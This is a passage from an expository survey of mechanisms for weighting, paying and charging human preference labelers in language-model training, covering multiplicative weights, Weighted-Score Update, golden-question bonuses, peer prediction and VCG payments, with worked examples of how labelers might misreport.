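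The 2024 and 2026 papers treat the median differently. In 2024, Hao and Duan called it untruthful because they assumed that each labeler wants their own report to be the median. Under that assumption, if everyone else reports 0.3, a labeler with a different opinion should also report 0.3. The usual proof that the median resists manipulation assumes instead that labelers want the result to be close to their own view. The 2026 paper's analysis criticizes only the median's regret, although its conclusion still lists the median among the untruthful methods. The criticism of regret holds whatever the labelers want, because the median gives no extra influence to a labeler who is always right. If most of the others are wrong, the median's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

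### What the experiments tested

None of Hao and Duan's experiments used human judgments of text. In the 2024 simulation, they took prompts from Reddit posts but generated both the labelers' preferences and the correct answers at random. With 100 labelers and 50 prompts per round, the regret per round fell toward zero under their rule but stayed above zero under averaging and the median.

In 2026, Hao and Duan simulated five labelers over 500 rounds of 20 questions each. The best labeler's reports were off by at most 0.1, the next best's by between 0.45 and 0.55, and the worst's by between 0.75 and 0.85. By the end, the best labeler had over 90% of the weight. This was an easy test, because real labelers differ by much less. A labeler who is off by 0.5 is no more useful than one who always answers 0.5, and the three worst labelers leaned toward the wrong answer every time.

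Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy. The labelers were radio users whose probability estimates, according to the paper, came with a dataset of about 500,000 transmissions. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. Their rule had the highest win rate of the six methods they compared, followed by the median. Models trained with EM or Hedge performed worse than the original GPT-2.

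The result for Hedge is hard to interpret. For five labelers and 20 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.27. The largest possible error then multiplies a weight by 0.73 under Hao and Duan's rule and by 0.77 under Hedge with the same step size, so identical reports would produce similar weights. The gap in results must come mainly from false reports, and Hao and Duan don't explain how they generated these. At that step size, a labeler who believes 0.8 would do best to report about 0.83 under Hedge, and that much exaggeration should do little damage. The win rate is also a generous measure, because it counts the questions that the trained model got right and the original got wrong without subtracting those where training replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

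### Influence is a share of the total

Hao and Duan's proof of honesty concerns a labeler's raw weight, the number the developer multiplies after each round. But a labeler's influence is their share of the total weight, because the developer divides by that total when computing the aggregate. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, had already shown that a labeler who cares about their share can gain by misreporting under this same rule, called multiplicative weights.

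In their example, a labeler believes that an outcome has a probability of 0.5, and everyone else reports 0. Take three labelers with equal weights and a step size of 0.5. If the outcome is 1, the other two are completely wrong and lose half their weight. The total is then small, so each unit of raw weight makes up a larger share of it. If the outcome is 0, the others lose nothing and each unit is worth less. The labeler should therefore try to be closer to the truth in the case where weight is worth more, by reporting something above 0.5. For a report $p$, the expected share is

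$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\frac{1}{2}(1-p)^2}{2-\frac{1}{2}(1-p)^2} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\frac{1}{2}p^2}{3-\frac{1}{2}p^2}$$

The best report is about 0.53, but it raises the expected share only from 0.3855 to 0.3857, so calculating it is hardly worth the effort.

The distortion can be larger in a bigger group. If 99 of 100 labelers report 0, the remaining labeler's best report is about 0.66, which raises their expected share by 1.5%. The step size matters more than the number of labelers. At the recommended step size of 0.02, the same labeler's best report is about 0.505. In practice, then, a labeler's best report under Hao and Duan's rule is close to what they believe, even though the proof doesn't cover what labelers are likely to want. The proof does apply if the developer pays labelers in proportion to their raw weights.

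A more serious gap is that these labelers are assumed to want weight for its own sake. A labeler may instead want weight in order to make the model more cautious or have it favor a particular product. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, the most misleading report possible reduces a labeler's weight by at most 2%. A labeler who has built up a large share by being accurate can therefore lie on the few questions they care about and lose little of it. In the final round there is no penalty for lying, because there is no later round in which the lost weight would matter.

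### Weighted-Score Update

Labelers have an incentive to misreport for a larger share because the calculation divides by a total that depends on everyone's errors. Freeman and colleagues borrowed an idea from betting to design a rule, Weighted-Score Update, that doesn't need this division.

Let $\pi_i$ be labeler $i$'s share of the influence, $\ell_i$ their squared error in this round, and $\bar\ell = \sum_j \pi_j \ell_j$ the average error, weighted by share. Suppose the shares are money, and each labeler stakes all of theirs on their own report. A betting scheme that Lambert and coauthors had published in 2008 pays labeler $i$

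$$\pi_i\,(1 - \ell_i + \bar\ell)$$

Labelers who are more accurate than average win money from those who are less accurate. Total winnings equal total losses, so the payouts add up to 1, as the stakes did, and the developer can use them directly as the new shares.

Staking everything would be too harsh. Suppose 100 labelers have equal shares, and one is certain and wrong while the rest are certain and right. That labeler's share would fall from 1% to 0.01% in a single round, and could take a long time to recover. In Weighted-Score Update, each labeler stakes only a fraction $\eta$ of their share and keeps the rest:

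$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} \;=\; (1-\eta)\,\pi_i + \eta\,\pi_i(1-\ell_i+\bar\ell) \;=\; \pi_i\,\bigl(1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\bigr)$$

This resembles multiplicative weights, with the average error subtracted from the labeler's own error. The labeler's report affects the new share through $\ell_i$ and through $\bar\ell$, which contains $\pi_i \ell_i$. Together these contribute $-\eta\,\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,\ell_i$. The coefficient of $\ell_i$ is negative and already fixed when the labeler reports, so the labeler maximizes their expected share by minimizing their expected squared error, which means reporting honestly. In the example with three labelers, an honest report of 0.5 now gives an expected share of 0.3611, and a report of 0.53 lowers it to 0.3610.

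With $K$ labelers and $\eta = \sqrt{\ln K / T}$, the regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln K}$, or 429 for 100 labelers and 10,000 rounds. This bound holds because the best labeler's share starts at $1/K$ and can never exceed 1. If that labeler kept beating the average by a wide margin, their share would have to exceed 1.

Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts from a public contest to predict American football games. Of the 15,702 people who took part in the 2018–19 season, 302 made a prediction for all 267 games, and the researchers drew random groups from these. Weighted-Score Update had almost exactly the same regret as multiplicative weights, so its incentive for honest forecasts didn't make it perform noticeably worse than that rule. Hedge had lower regret than both. The researchers gave every rule the same forecasts, so the test didn't measure how people would have changed their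 forecasts in response to each one.

When the developer averages the reports and measures squared error, Hedge can use a large fixed step size, which gives it an advantage. With a step size of 0.5, its regret is at most $2 \ln N$, or about 9 for 100 labelers, however many rounds there are. But the large step size also gives labelers more reason to exaggerate. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a rule that gives labelers no reason to misreport could do as well.

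Averaging labelers' judgments is sometimes more accurate than matching the best labeler. In one simulation with 50 forecasters over 2,500 rounds, every rule that averaged the forecasts did better than the best single forecaster because individual errors canceled out. A rule that gives nearly all the influence to one labeler loses this benefit.

### Labelers who look further ahead

Under Weighted-Score Update, labelers who care only about their share in the next round do best by reporting honestly. A labeler who plans two rounds ahead can gain by misreporting, as an example from Freeman and colleagues shows. Her belief is 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, while her only rival reports 0.4 and then 0. She expects to beat the rival in the second round, and a win moves the most influence when the two shares are close to equal, so she gains from a slightly safer first report, which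 makes her share swing less. With $\eta = 0.5$, reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7 raises her expected final share by about one millionth.

A lottery can remove even this incentive. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, present one called FPL-ELF, building on a lottery that Freeman and colleagues had tested without proving a regret bound. Before each new round, the developer goes back over every past round and does the following:

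1. Pick one labeler at random, with an equal chance for each.
2. Give that labeler a penalty point with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\ell$, where $\ell$ is their squared error in that past round. Nobody else gets a point for it.
3. After covering all past rounds, add up the points and use the report of the labeler with the fewest, with a small random number to break ties.

A labeler who was off by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04 and gets a point 51% of the time when picked. One who was off by 0.8 gets a point 66% of the time. Each report affects only the labeler's own chance of a point for that round. Reporting honestly makes that chance as small as possible, so it is the labeler's best choice whichever later round they care about. The proof assumes that the labeler's beliefs about different rounds are independent, an assumption that would fail for two questions about the same road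 on the same evening.

This randomness makes the rule slower to find the best labeler. The table compares how regret grows when every labeler answers every question. The last column leaves out constant factors, and the most any rule could lose in 10,000 rounds is 10,000.

| Rule | Honesty is best for labelers who want | Growth of regret | T = 10,000 and N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, tuned for squared error | neither more weight nor a larger share | ln N | 5 |
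| Multiplicative weights | more raw weight | √(T ln N) | 215 |
| Weighted-Score Update | a larger share in the next round | √(T ln N) | 215 |
| FPL-ELF | a larger share in any later round | √(TN) | 1,000 |
| Equal averaging | (weights never change) | T | 10,000 |

FPL-ELF's guarantee may be weaker than the table suggests. Komiyama and colleagues state the rate as $\sqrt{TN}$ in their abstract but multiply it by $\log T$ in their introduction, which would raise the table's figure from 1,000 to about 9,200 and make the guarantee nearly useless at this scale. They suspect that no rule that keeps labelers honest when they look far ahead can do better than $\sqrt{TN}$, but they haven't proved it. Freeman and colleagues recommend Weighted-Score Update even for labelers who plan ahead, because the known gain from cheating it is so small, and the figures support that recommendation.

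The guarantees are much weaker when the developer hears from only one labeler per round, as is common with preference data. For 100 labelers and 10,000 rounds, Freeman and colleagues' bound for this case is about 18,000, which is more than the rule could lose. Hao and Duan's version has a bound of about 11,400, which is also too large to be informative, and their proof mistakenly replaces a term with a smaller one at a step that needs a larger one. The rule also keeps every weight above the same minimum, and even good labelers' weights sink toward that minimum as their errors add up, so over a long enough run the developer would choose labelers almost equally often. This didn't show in the simulations, where the best labeler made almost no errors.

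### Outcomes that arrive wrong or never arrive

All these ways of rewarding accuracy need an outcome that the developer eventually observes. Hao and Duan's traffic example has one because California collects data from nearly 40,000 sensors in its road surfaces and passes it on after a delay. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing, such as tasks on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, lacks such an outcome. Most preference labeling lacks one too, because no later event can show which answer to a question of taste was right.

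Hao and Duan (2024) proposed measuring labelers' accuracy against customers' experience with the trained model. Labelers would then earn weight by predicting what customers like. That may be what the company wants, but labelers would no longer be reporting their own preferences, and those with unusual tastes would have to ignore their tastes to keep any influence.

The developer could instead update the weights only on golden questions, whose answers are known, and use the resulting weights for all questions. Labelers can't tell which questions are golden, so they have reason to be honest on all of them. But learning is slower. If one question in 20 is golden, 10,000 scored questions require 200,000 in all. And a labeler who earned a large weight on questions of fact may have no better judgment of tone than anyone else.

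Outcomes can also be wrong. The 2026 paper covers the case where each recorded outcome has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the opposite of the truth. A labeler who wants weight should then predict the record instead of the truth, so one who believes $b$ does best to report

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,b + \varepsilon$$

If one outcome in ten is wrong, a labeler who is 90% sure should report 0.82. Reports never differ from the labeler's belief by more than $\varepsilon$, but the bound on regret rises by up to $2\varepsilon$ per round. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 labelers and 10,000 rounds, it goes from less than 0.05 per round to almost 0.25. If the best labeler makes no errors, the higher bound guarantees an aggregate hardly better than one that always answers 0.5.

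Even this limited protection depends on the mistakes in the record being independent of what labelers report. That assumption is reasonable when a faulty road sensor records the outcome, but much less so when the outcome is the verdict of a reviewer who believes the same myths as many of the labelers. Suppose the reviewer is wrong on one question in ten, always because of a popular misconception. A labeler who shares the reviewer's beliefs appears perfect, while an expert who is always certain and right appears completely wrong on a tenth of the questions. With one question per round and $\alpha$ at 0.02, the expert's weight after 10,000 rounds is about a billionth of the other labeler's. The rule then amplifies the reviewer's misconceptions, and the expert could have kept their weight only by repeating them.

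## Paying labelers for effort and honesty

Most contractors label for money, so pay is a more direct incentive for them than influence over the model. But developers can't see how carefully a labeler reads two responses, so they usually base pay on how the labeler does on golden questions, which are tasks with known answers that developers also use to estimate accuracy.

### A bonus for passing golden questions

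Suppose a batch of work contains ten golden questions, and the labeler earns a bonus for getting at least seven right. A careful labeler who is right 80% of the time passes 88% of the time, and someone who guesses passes 17% of the time. Careful work raises the chance of a bonus by about 71 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.71, or about 1.4, times the cost of the effort for careful work to be worthwhile. If careful work on the batch costs the labeler the equivalent of $10 in time and tedium, the labeler does better by guessing when the bonus is below about $14.

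Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, and Liu, Wang and colleagues analyze such bonuses with a principal–agent model, which economists use for employers who can't observe how hard someone works. The company first announces how it will pay. The labeler then chooses $\eta$, the share of tasks to do carefully, and in the basic version answers the rest by tossing a coin. The labeler picks the $\eta$ that maximizes

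$$\mathbb{E}[\,G(w)\,] - c(\eta)$$

where $w$ is the pay, $G(w)$ is what that pay is worth to the labeler and $c(\eta)$ is the cost of the effort. Each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, so labelers dislike pay that depends on luck. The company wants the best data for its money, but it has to offer enough to keep the labeler from taking other work.

Unlike in the simple example, labelers can choose any level of effort between guessing and careful work. For example, a labeler might care only about average earnings and have an effort cost of $10 for doing every task carefully, and proportionally less for doing only some of them carefully. With a $15 bonus, this labeler earns an average of $3.19 after the cost of effort by doing every task carefully, and $2.58 by guessing. Doing 87% of the tasks carefully earns $3.31, so the labeler does that. The bonus has to reach about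 $19 before careful work on every task earns the most.

Adding more golden questions doesn't fully solve this. With 100 of them and a pass mark of 70, someone who always worked carefully would fail only 0.6% of the time. A labeler who knows this and is offered a $15 bonus does best by being careful on 90% of tasks and failing about 4% of the time. With 1,000 golden questions and a pass mark of 700, the labeler does best by being careful on 77% of tasks and fails about 1% of the time. The company can raise the pass mark in response, but the labeler will again do just enough careful work to expect a score a little above it.

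Because labelers can change how much effort they make, the company gains less from checking their work. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, with the best bonus scheme for $n$ golden questions, the effect of luck on who passes shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed. Luck costs the company money because labelers want extra pay for the risk of working well and failing anyway.

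Liu, Wang and colleagues find that linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of checks the labeler passes, serves the company better in the long run than a bonus. One unlucky answer then costs the labeler a few cents instead of the whole bonus. With $n$ checks, the company's shortfall under linear pay, compared with what it could achieve if it saw effort directly, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and no payment scheme can make it shrink faster. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall by 75% under linear pay and by about 56% under a bonus. Earlier work had found bonuses optimal, but it assumed that people choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

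### Questions that labelers can't recognize

All of this assumes that labelers treat golden questions like any others. If a labeler in the $15 example can recognize the ten golden questions in a batch of 200, they can work carefully on only those ten, which costs 50 cents of effort, and pass 88% of the time. This nets them $12.69 on average, almost four times as much as honest work, and the other 190 labels are worthless.

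Labelers can recognize a golden question by its style, for instance when it is much easier than the rest or contains an obvious planted mistake. Verified answers are expensive, so companies reuse golden questions, and labelers who compare notes in a group chat can guess that a question they have all seen is probably golden. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using at least a few dozen golden questions, partly because a small set is easier to attack this way.

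They also recommend that golden questions look like ordinary ones and have nearly certain answers. To find such questions, they take comparisons from the company's own data and keep those on which an existing reward model is most confident. Experts can then check this shortlist. On most of the six public datasets, the reward model agreed with the human label in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

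An experiment tested the method with 90 labelers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Some golden questions were selected using the reward model, and others were the attention checks common in surveys, which contain an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Labelers who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger when the golden questions were the ones selected using the reward model. This is evidence that realistic golden questions identify good labelers better than attention checks do, but it doesn't establish that a bonus based on them makes anyone work harder.

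The two recommendations also conflict. Comparisons with nearly certain answers are usually easy, and a quick glance may be enough to get them right. A labeler who spends three seconds on every pair could pass all the golden questions and still do poor work on the close comparisons, where careful reading matters most.

Close comparisons can't be golden questions because there is no answer to check against. If 75% of careful people prefer one response, a careful labeler and a careful expert agree only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), while a guesser agrees with the expert 50% of the time. It takes many checks to tell these rates apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, on three of four public datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per labeler. If each labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would do better to have the experts label the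 data.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving labelers the same comparison twice, which produces a much clearer signal for setting pay. If a careful person repeats their choice 95% of the time, the company only has to distinguish that from the 50% expected from random guessing. But once pay depends on consistency, labelers have reason to remember their answers or follow a simple rule.

### What contractors face in practice

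Real contracts often leave out the bonus. The Mercor contractors in Mint's report, for example, earn hourly rates. Hourly pay covers the time that careful reading takes, but it also covers time spent doing nothing, which helps explain why Mercor tracks working time. Pay per task doesn't cover the extra time that care takes. Suppose a careful batch takes two hours, a careless one takes half an hour, and the labeler could earn $45 an hour elsewhere. Care then costs the labeler $67.50 in lost earnings, and the ten-question test would need a bonus of about $95 to make care worthwhile.

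For many contractors, the main reward for careful work is getting more of it. If a labeler expects ten more batches, each worth $20 more than any other available work, passing the quality check is worth $200. This incentive is much weaker if the project may stop without warning, as Katya's did after two days. Tighter time limits, like those bianet's contractor described, make careful work even harder.

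There is some evidence of cheating beyond the Mercor contractors who used AI, but it doesn't show how common cheating is. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the labeling platform Outlier and complained about people who "tried to cheat and scam the system". Liu, Wang and colleagues cite estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, though some of that must be honest disagreement.

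Labelers also have to trust the company. The models assume that the company pays whenever a labeler passes, but it writes and marks the golden questions itself and saves money whenever a labeler fails. A labeler who suspects unfair marking has less reason to work carefully, because good work may not earn the bonus.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Peer prediction pays labelers based on how their reports relate to other labelers' reports, so it needs no known answers. The simplest version pays labelers for agreeing. If two careful labelers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree 68% of the time. At $1 per match, each earns 68 cents per question on average. If both always click the first response without reading anything, each earns $1 per question.

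Even a labeler who reads everything can have reason to misreport if she is paid for agreeing with a peer. Suppose she expects 80% of people to prefer the more polite of two answers. She reads them and prefers the blunt one, which lowers her estimate to 60%. She is still more likely to match her peer, and so be paid, if she chooses the polite answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that paying for agreement rewards honesty only if a labeler's own opinion is always the one a peer is most likely to hold, which is not the case for people with unusual views.

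In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying labelers for agreeing with a peer on the same question and deducting money when their answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different question. People who always click the first response agree just as often in both cases, so they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers, in a method called correlated agreement. Under this method, honest reporting pays at least as much as anything else the labelers could do together, and more than answering without looking.

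Correlated agreement requires questions that are similar a priori and independent of one another. Comparisons among the same few responses aren't independent, because a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C.

### A bonus and a penalty for comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this connection between comparisons into the basis for payment. Suppose Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cho compares C with A. Write each report as 1 if the labeler prefers the first answer named and −1 otherwise. Ana's payment in dollars is

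$$s_{\text{Ana}}\, s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ana}}\, s_{\text{Cho}}$$

She gains by matching Ben and loses by matching Cho. The table lists every case.

| Ben prefers | Cho prefers | Ana reports A over B | Ana reports B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | +$2 | −$2 |
| B to C | C to A | −$2 | +$2 |
| C to B | C to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | 0 | 0 |

Ana earns $2 when the other two reports place C between the two answers she compared, in the order she gave. She loses $2 when the three reports form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

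Honesty pays because Ana's own opinion helps her predict the other two reports. If she prefers A to B, A is probably a strong answer and B a weak one, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. For example, suppose all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely to be the true one, and labelers compare neighbors in the ranking correctly 70% of the time and the best and worst answers correctly 90% of the time. When Ana prefers A to B, there is a 58% chance that Ben prefers C to B and a 42% chance that Cho prefers C to A. On average, an honest report earns her 32 cents, a false one loses her 32 cents, and a guess earns nothing. Reading the answers is therefore worthwhile for her if she values the effort at less than 32 cents.

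This assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C is larger than either of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, but a divided group may violate it. Of the ten labelers in the earlier example, six prefer A to B and all ten prefer B to C, but only six prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that labelers have no reason to favor either answer before reading it, and that it doesn't matter which labeler gets which pair.

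The method requires extra comparisons because every pair needs two others that complete a triangle. Chen, Feng and Yu show that a developer can always arrange this with at most six times as many comparisons as it planned. The developer can also add $2 to every payment so that nobody owes money, which doesn't change anyone's best report.

### What the payment guarantees

Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, any labeler who isn't will earn less on average. There are other equilibria too. If everyone clicks at random, no single labeler can gain by reading the answers, but they all earn zero on average. If everyone reports the opposite of what they think, they earn exactly as much as honest labelers do, and no payment rule can prevent this without some outside information about what people tend to prefer. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty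 pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which all labelers use the same strategy. They acknowledge that labelers using different strategies might earn more, but expect that to require complex coordination.

A simpler kind of coordination may be more dangerous. In the model, a labeler's report can depend only on which answer the labeler prefers, but real labelers can also see which answer is longer. If everyone chooses the longer answer and all orders of length are equally likely, the reports never form a circle, and C falls between A and B a third of the time. Each labeler then earns 67 cents on average, more than twice the 32 cents for honest work, and no labeler can gain by being the only one to switch to honest reports. Labelers wouldn't need to talk to each other, because the rule is easy to guess. To counter this, a developer would have to mix in some golden questions where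 the shorter answer is clearly better.

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on two existing datasets. The first contains people's rankings of ten types of sushi. They chose 249 people who were alike (women aged 30 to 49, mostly raised in the same part of Japan, who had taken more than five minutes over their rankings), because a mixed group would have broken the assumptions more often. They then averaged each person's payment over 100 random sets of comparisons. More than 75% of people would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A person who answered at random while everyone else was honest would have tended to earn less.

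The second test used data on 1,892 users of Last.fm, a music site with a social network, and a version of the payment that doesn't involve comparisons. Under this version, users report whether they listen to an artist, earn money for giving the same answer as a friend, and lose money for giving the same answer as someone who isn't a friend. For Lady Gaga, the average payment would have been 0.37 with the real data and close to zero with random answers. In both tests, the researchers calculated payments from existing data. Nobody received them, so the tests don't show how people would respond to such payments.

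Labelers with minority tastes can lose money by answering honestly. In the example with Ana, a labeler whose preferences are the exact reverse of everyone else's loses 32 cents per honest answer and earns 32 cents by reporting the opposite. Chen, Feng and Yu consider the method reasonable for judging the quality of language models' answers, where people largely agree, but not for political opinions. A developer who used it on questions of taste would be paying labelers in the minority to misreport their preferences.

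Real labelers are more likely to try things and keep doing what pays than to calculate an equilibrium. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) shows that under the related correlated agreement payment, with two possible answers, labelers who learn in certain ways from past rewards end up reporting truthfully. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) considers a developer who has to learn over time how much to offer. Under its scheme, the equilibrium labelers prefer is to work when the price justifies it and report honestly.

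In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan address effort and honesty together, using the same assumptions about preferences as reward modeling. They list three properties that a payment scheme should have, including one meant to rule out equilibria in which labelers answer without looking at what they are labeling. They conjecture that their proposed scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, has all three, but have not yet proved it.

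### When a cutoff undoes the incentive

Most peer prediction schemes make honesty the best way to earn a high average score. This encourages honesty if pay rises in proportion to the score. But companies often prefer to pay a bonus for scores above a cutoff, and Zhang and colleagues show that this can make lying worthwhile.

Suppose two labelers mark responses as "harmful" or "fine", and each finds 10% of them harmful. They agree that a response is harmful 6% of the time and that it is fine 86% of the time. A scheme called Peer Truth Serum pays more for agreeing on a rare answer, here $10 for a match on "harmful" and $1.11 for a match on "fine". Honest reports earn about $1.56 per response on average, while always reporting "harmful" earns $1. But suppose the company instead treats these amounts as scores and pays a bonus only if the score on a randomly chosen response is at least 5. An honest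 labeler then wins the bonus 6% of the time, while one who always reports "harmful" wins it 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues want honesty to give a labeler the best chance of clearing every possible cutoff. One way to do this is to use the score to set the labeler's chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example, a score of 10 would win the prize for certain and a score of 1.11 would win it 11% of the time. The honest labeler would then win about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the labeler who always reports "harmful". Because a labeler either wins the prize or doesn't, anyone who wants it prefers the strategy with the higher average score.

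The drawback is that luck plays a larger part, so good work is harder to tell from bad. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each reduces this problem. Zhang and colleagues also propose a scheme for questions with two possible answers, called enforced agreement. The developer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear. If a labeler gives one answer too often, the developer switches randomly chosen reports of it to the other answer, then pays for plain agreement. Labelers gain nothing by adding extra reports of the popular answer, because the developer switches the same number back. In most settings of their two-answer tests, requiring an even split made scores respond more clearly to effort than the other schemes with this guarantee did.

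### Charging labelers for their influence

A labeler who wants to change the model's behavior may not care about a small bonus. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, charge that labeler for influence. Everyone states what each outcome is worth to them, and the outcome with the highest total value wins. Each person then pays the loss that their participation imposes on the others.

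Suppose one labeler values answer A at $5, and two others value answer B at $3 and $1. A wins by $5 to $4. Without the first labeler, B would have won, which is worth $4 in total to the other two, so the first labeler pays $4 and comes out $1 ahead. Claiming that A is worth $100 would change nothing, because the price depends only on the others' reports. The labeler who values B at $3 could make B win by claiming $5, but would then pay $4 for an outcome worth $3 to them. The payments let this rule escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

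Charging labelers for the harm their reports do to others also removes the reason to exaggerate when reports are averaged. In the earlier example, three labelers wanted caution levels of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the first could move the average from 0.6 to 0.47 by reporting 0. Suppose each labeler's dissatisfaction is worth $100 times the squared distance between the result and their ideal. If the first labeler is honest, they bear $4 in dissatisfaction and pay $2 for the harm to the other two, for a total of $6. If they report 0, their dissatisfaction falls to 44 cents but the charge rises to $10.89, for a total of $11.33. Park and colleagues prove that a charge of this kind also works when labelers state the probability that they would choose each answer and the developer picks the aggregate with the smallest total distance from everyone's report. Honesty is then each labeler's best choice,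 whatever the others do.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the idea to groups that share the cost of one model, such as several hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider trains the policy $\pi$ that gives the groups the highest total value, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let $W_{-i}$ be that same total without group $i$'s value, and let $\pi_{-i}$ be the policy that the provider would have trained if group $i$ had stayed away. Group $i$ pays

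$$W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi)$$

Without payments, a group that places any value on its least favorite response can always gain by reporting a lower value for it. Payments make honest reporting each group's best choice, whatever the other groups report. If the provider's measurement of each reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, a group can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ per member by lying.

Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its tastes differed from the other group's. With payments, misreporting increased what a group paid by more than the group gained, so honesty was the best strategy in every case. To save computing,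 they chose among blends of two trained models instead of training a new one for each report.

### Who would accept the bill

Labelers expect to be paid, which is an obvious objection to charging them. A contractor won't pay to label, and a chatbot user who is charged for clicking thumbs-down will stop giving feedback. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF systems don't charge labelers. They suggest that a government could do so through taxes, or that a company could adjust what it pays each labeler.

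Adjusting pay is the more practical option. The developer could give every labeler a flat fee of $20 and subtract the charge, so the labeler in the caution example would take home $18. The incentive stays the same as long as the fee doesn't depend on the labeler's own report. But calculating the charges takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to find out what the model would have been like without each participant. For the 40 or so contractors who worked on OpenAI's instruction-following models, that would mean about 40 extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Comparing the final model with versions saved during training takes almost no extra computation but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping each extra run early keeps the guarantee, but some groups may then receive money instead of paying it.

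Labelers would also have to put a value on a model's behavior, which is hard for an answer about the South African president. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues instead estimate people's costs from comparisons. Their payments make honesty approximately optimal, and quadrupling the number of comparisons per person roughly halves the error. They tested the method on local electricity markets, where outcomes already have a monetary cost. With a chatbot, stating values in dollars would give wealthier people more influence.

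These charges don't encourage effort, because a labeler who guesses and doesn't change the result pays nothing, just like a careful labeler who doesn't change it. The charges therefore suit a few organizations with strong preferences and a budget better than a large contract workforce.

They also protect only against people who lie alone. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the two labelers who favor B agree to claim that it is worth $10 to each of them. B then wins by $20 to $5. If either labeler were removed, B would still win by $10 to $5, so neither changes the outcome alone and neither pays anything.

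## Robustness to mistaken and malicious labels

Payments and charges only discourage lying by labelers who care about the money they would lose. They don't correct a labeler who is sincerely mistaken or stop one who is willing to give up pay to spoil the model. A developer therefore needs an aggregate that stays close to the truth even when some labels are wrong.

### How far to trust the best labeler

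In the earlier example of five labelers, one is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. Under log-odds weights, which are the best choice when everyone is honest, the best labeler's vote alone decides every question. The developer could instead count the best labeler's vote one, two, three or five times, count everyone else's once, and split ties evenly.

| Weight of the best labeler's vote | Accuracy if all are honest | Accuracy if the best labeler guesses | Accuracy if the best labeler always votes wrong |
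|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 89% | 55% | 13% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 0% |

Gaining the last percentage point of accuracy reduces robustness far more than gaining the earlier ones. If the best labeler has a weight of 3, the other four labelers can still overrule that labeler when they all agree, but at a weight of 5 they can't. Raising the weight from 3 to 5 therefore increases accuracy by one percentage point if the best labeler is honest and lowers it by 13 if that labeler is hostile.

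A sensible cap depends on the probability $q$ that the best labeler turns hostile. The labeler is then right only $0.9(1-q)$ of the time, and the developer can calculate a log-odds weight from this lower accuracy. If $q$ is 10%, the accuracy is 0.81 and the weight is 1.45, about 3.6 times the 0.41 for each of the others. Any weight between 2 and 4 times the others' leads to the same decisions, so a weight of 3 is the right choice in the table. The developer should follow the best labeler alone only if $q$ is below about 7%. Above 23%, the best labeler should count the same as everyone else, and above 44% the developer should ignore that labeler's votes.

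The same reasoning gives a ceiling for labelers with perfect records. Someone who has a chance $q$ of turning hostile is right at most $1-q$ of the time, so their weight should never exceed

$$\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

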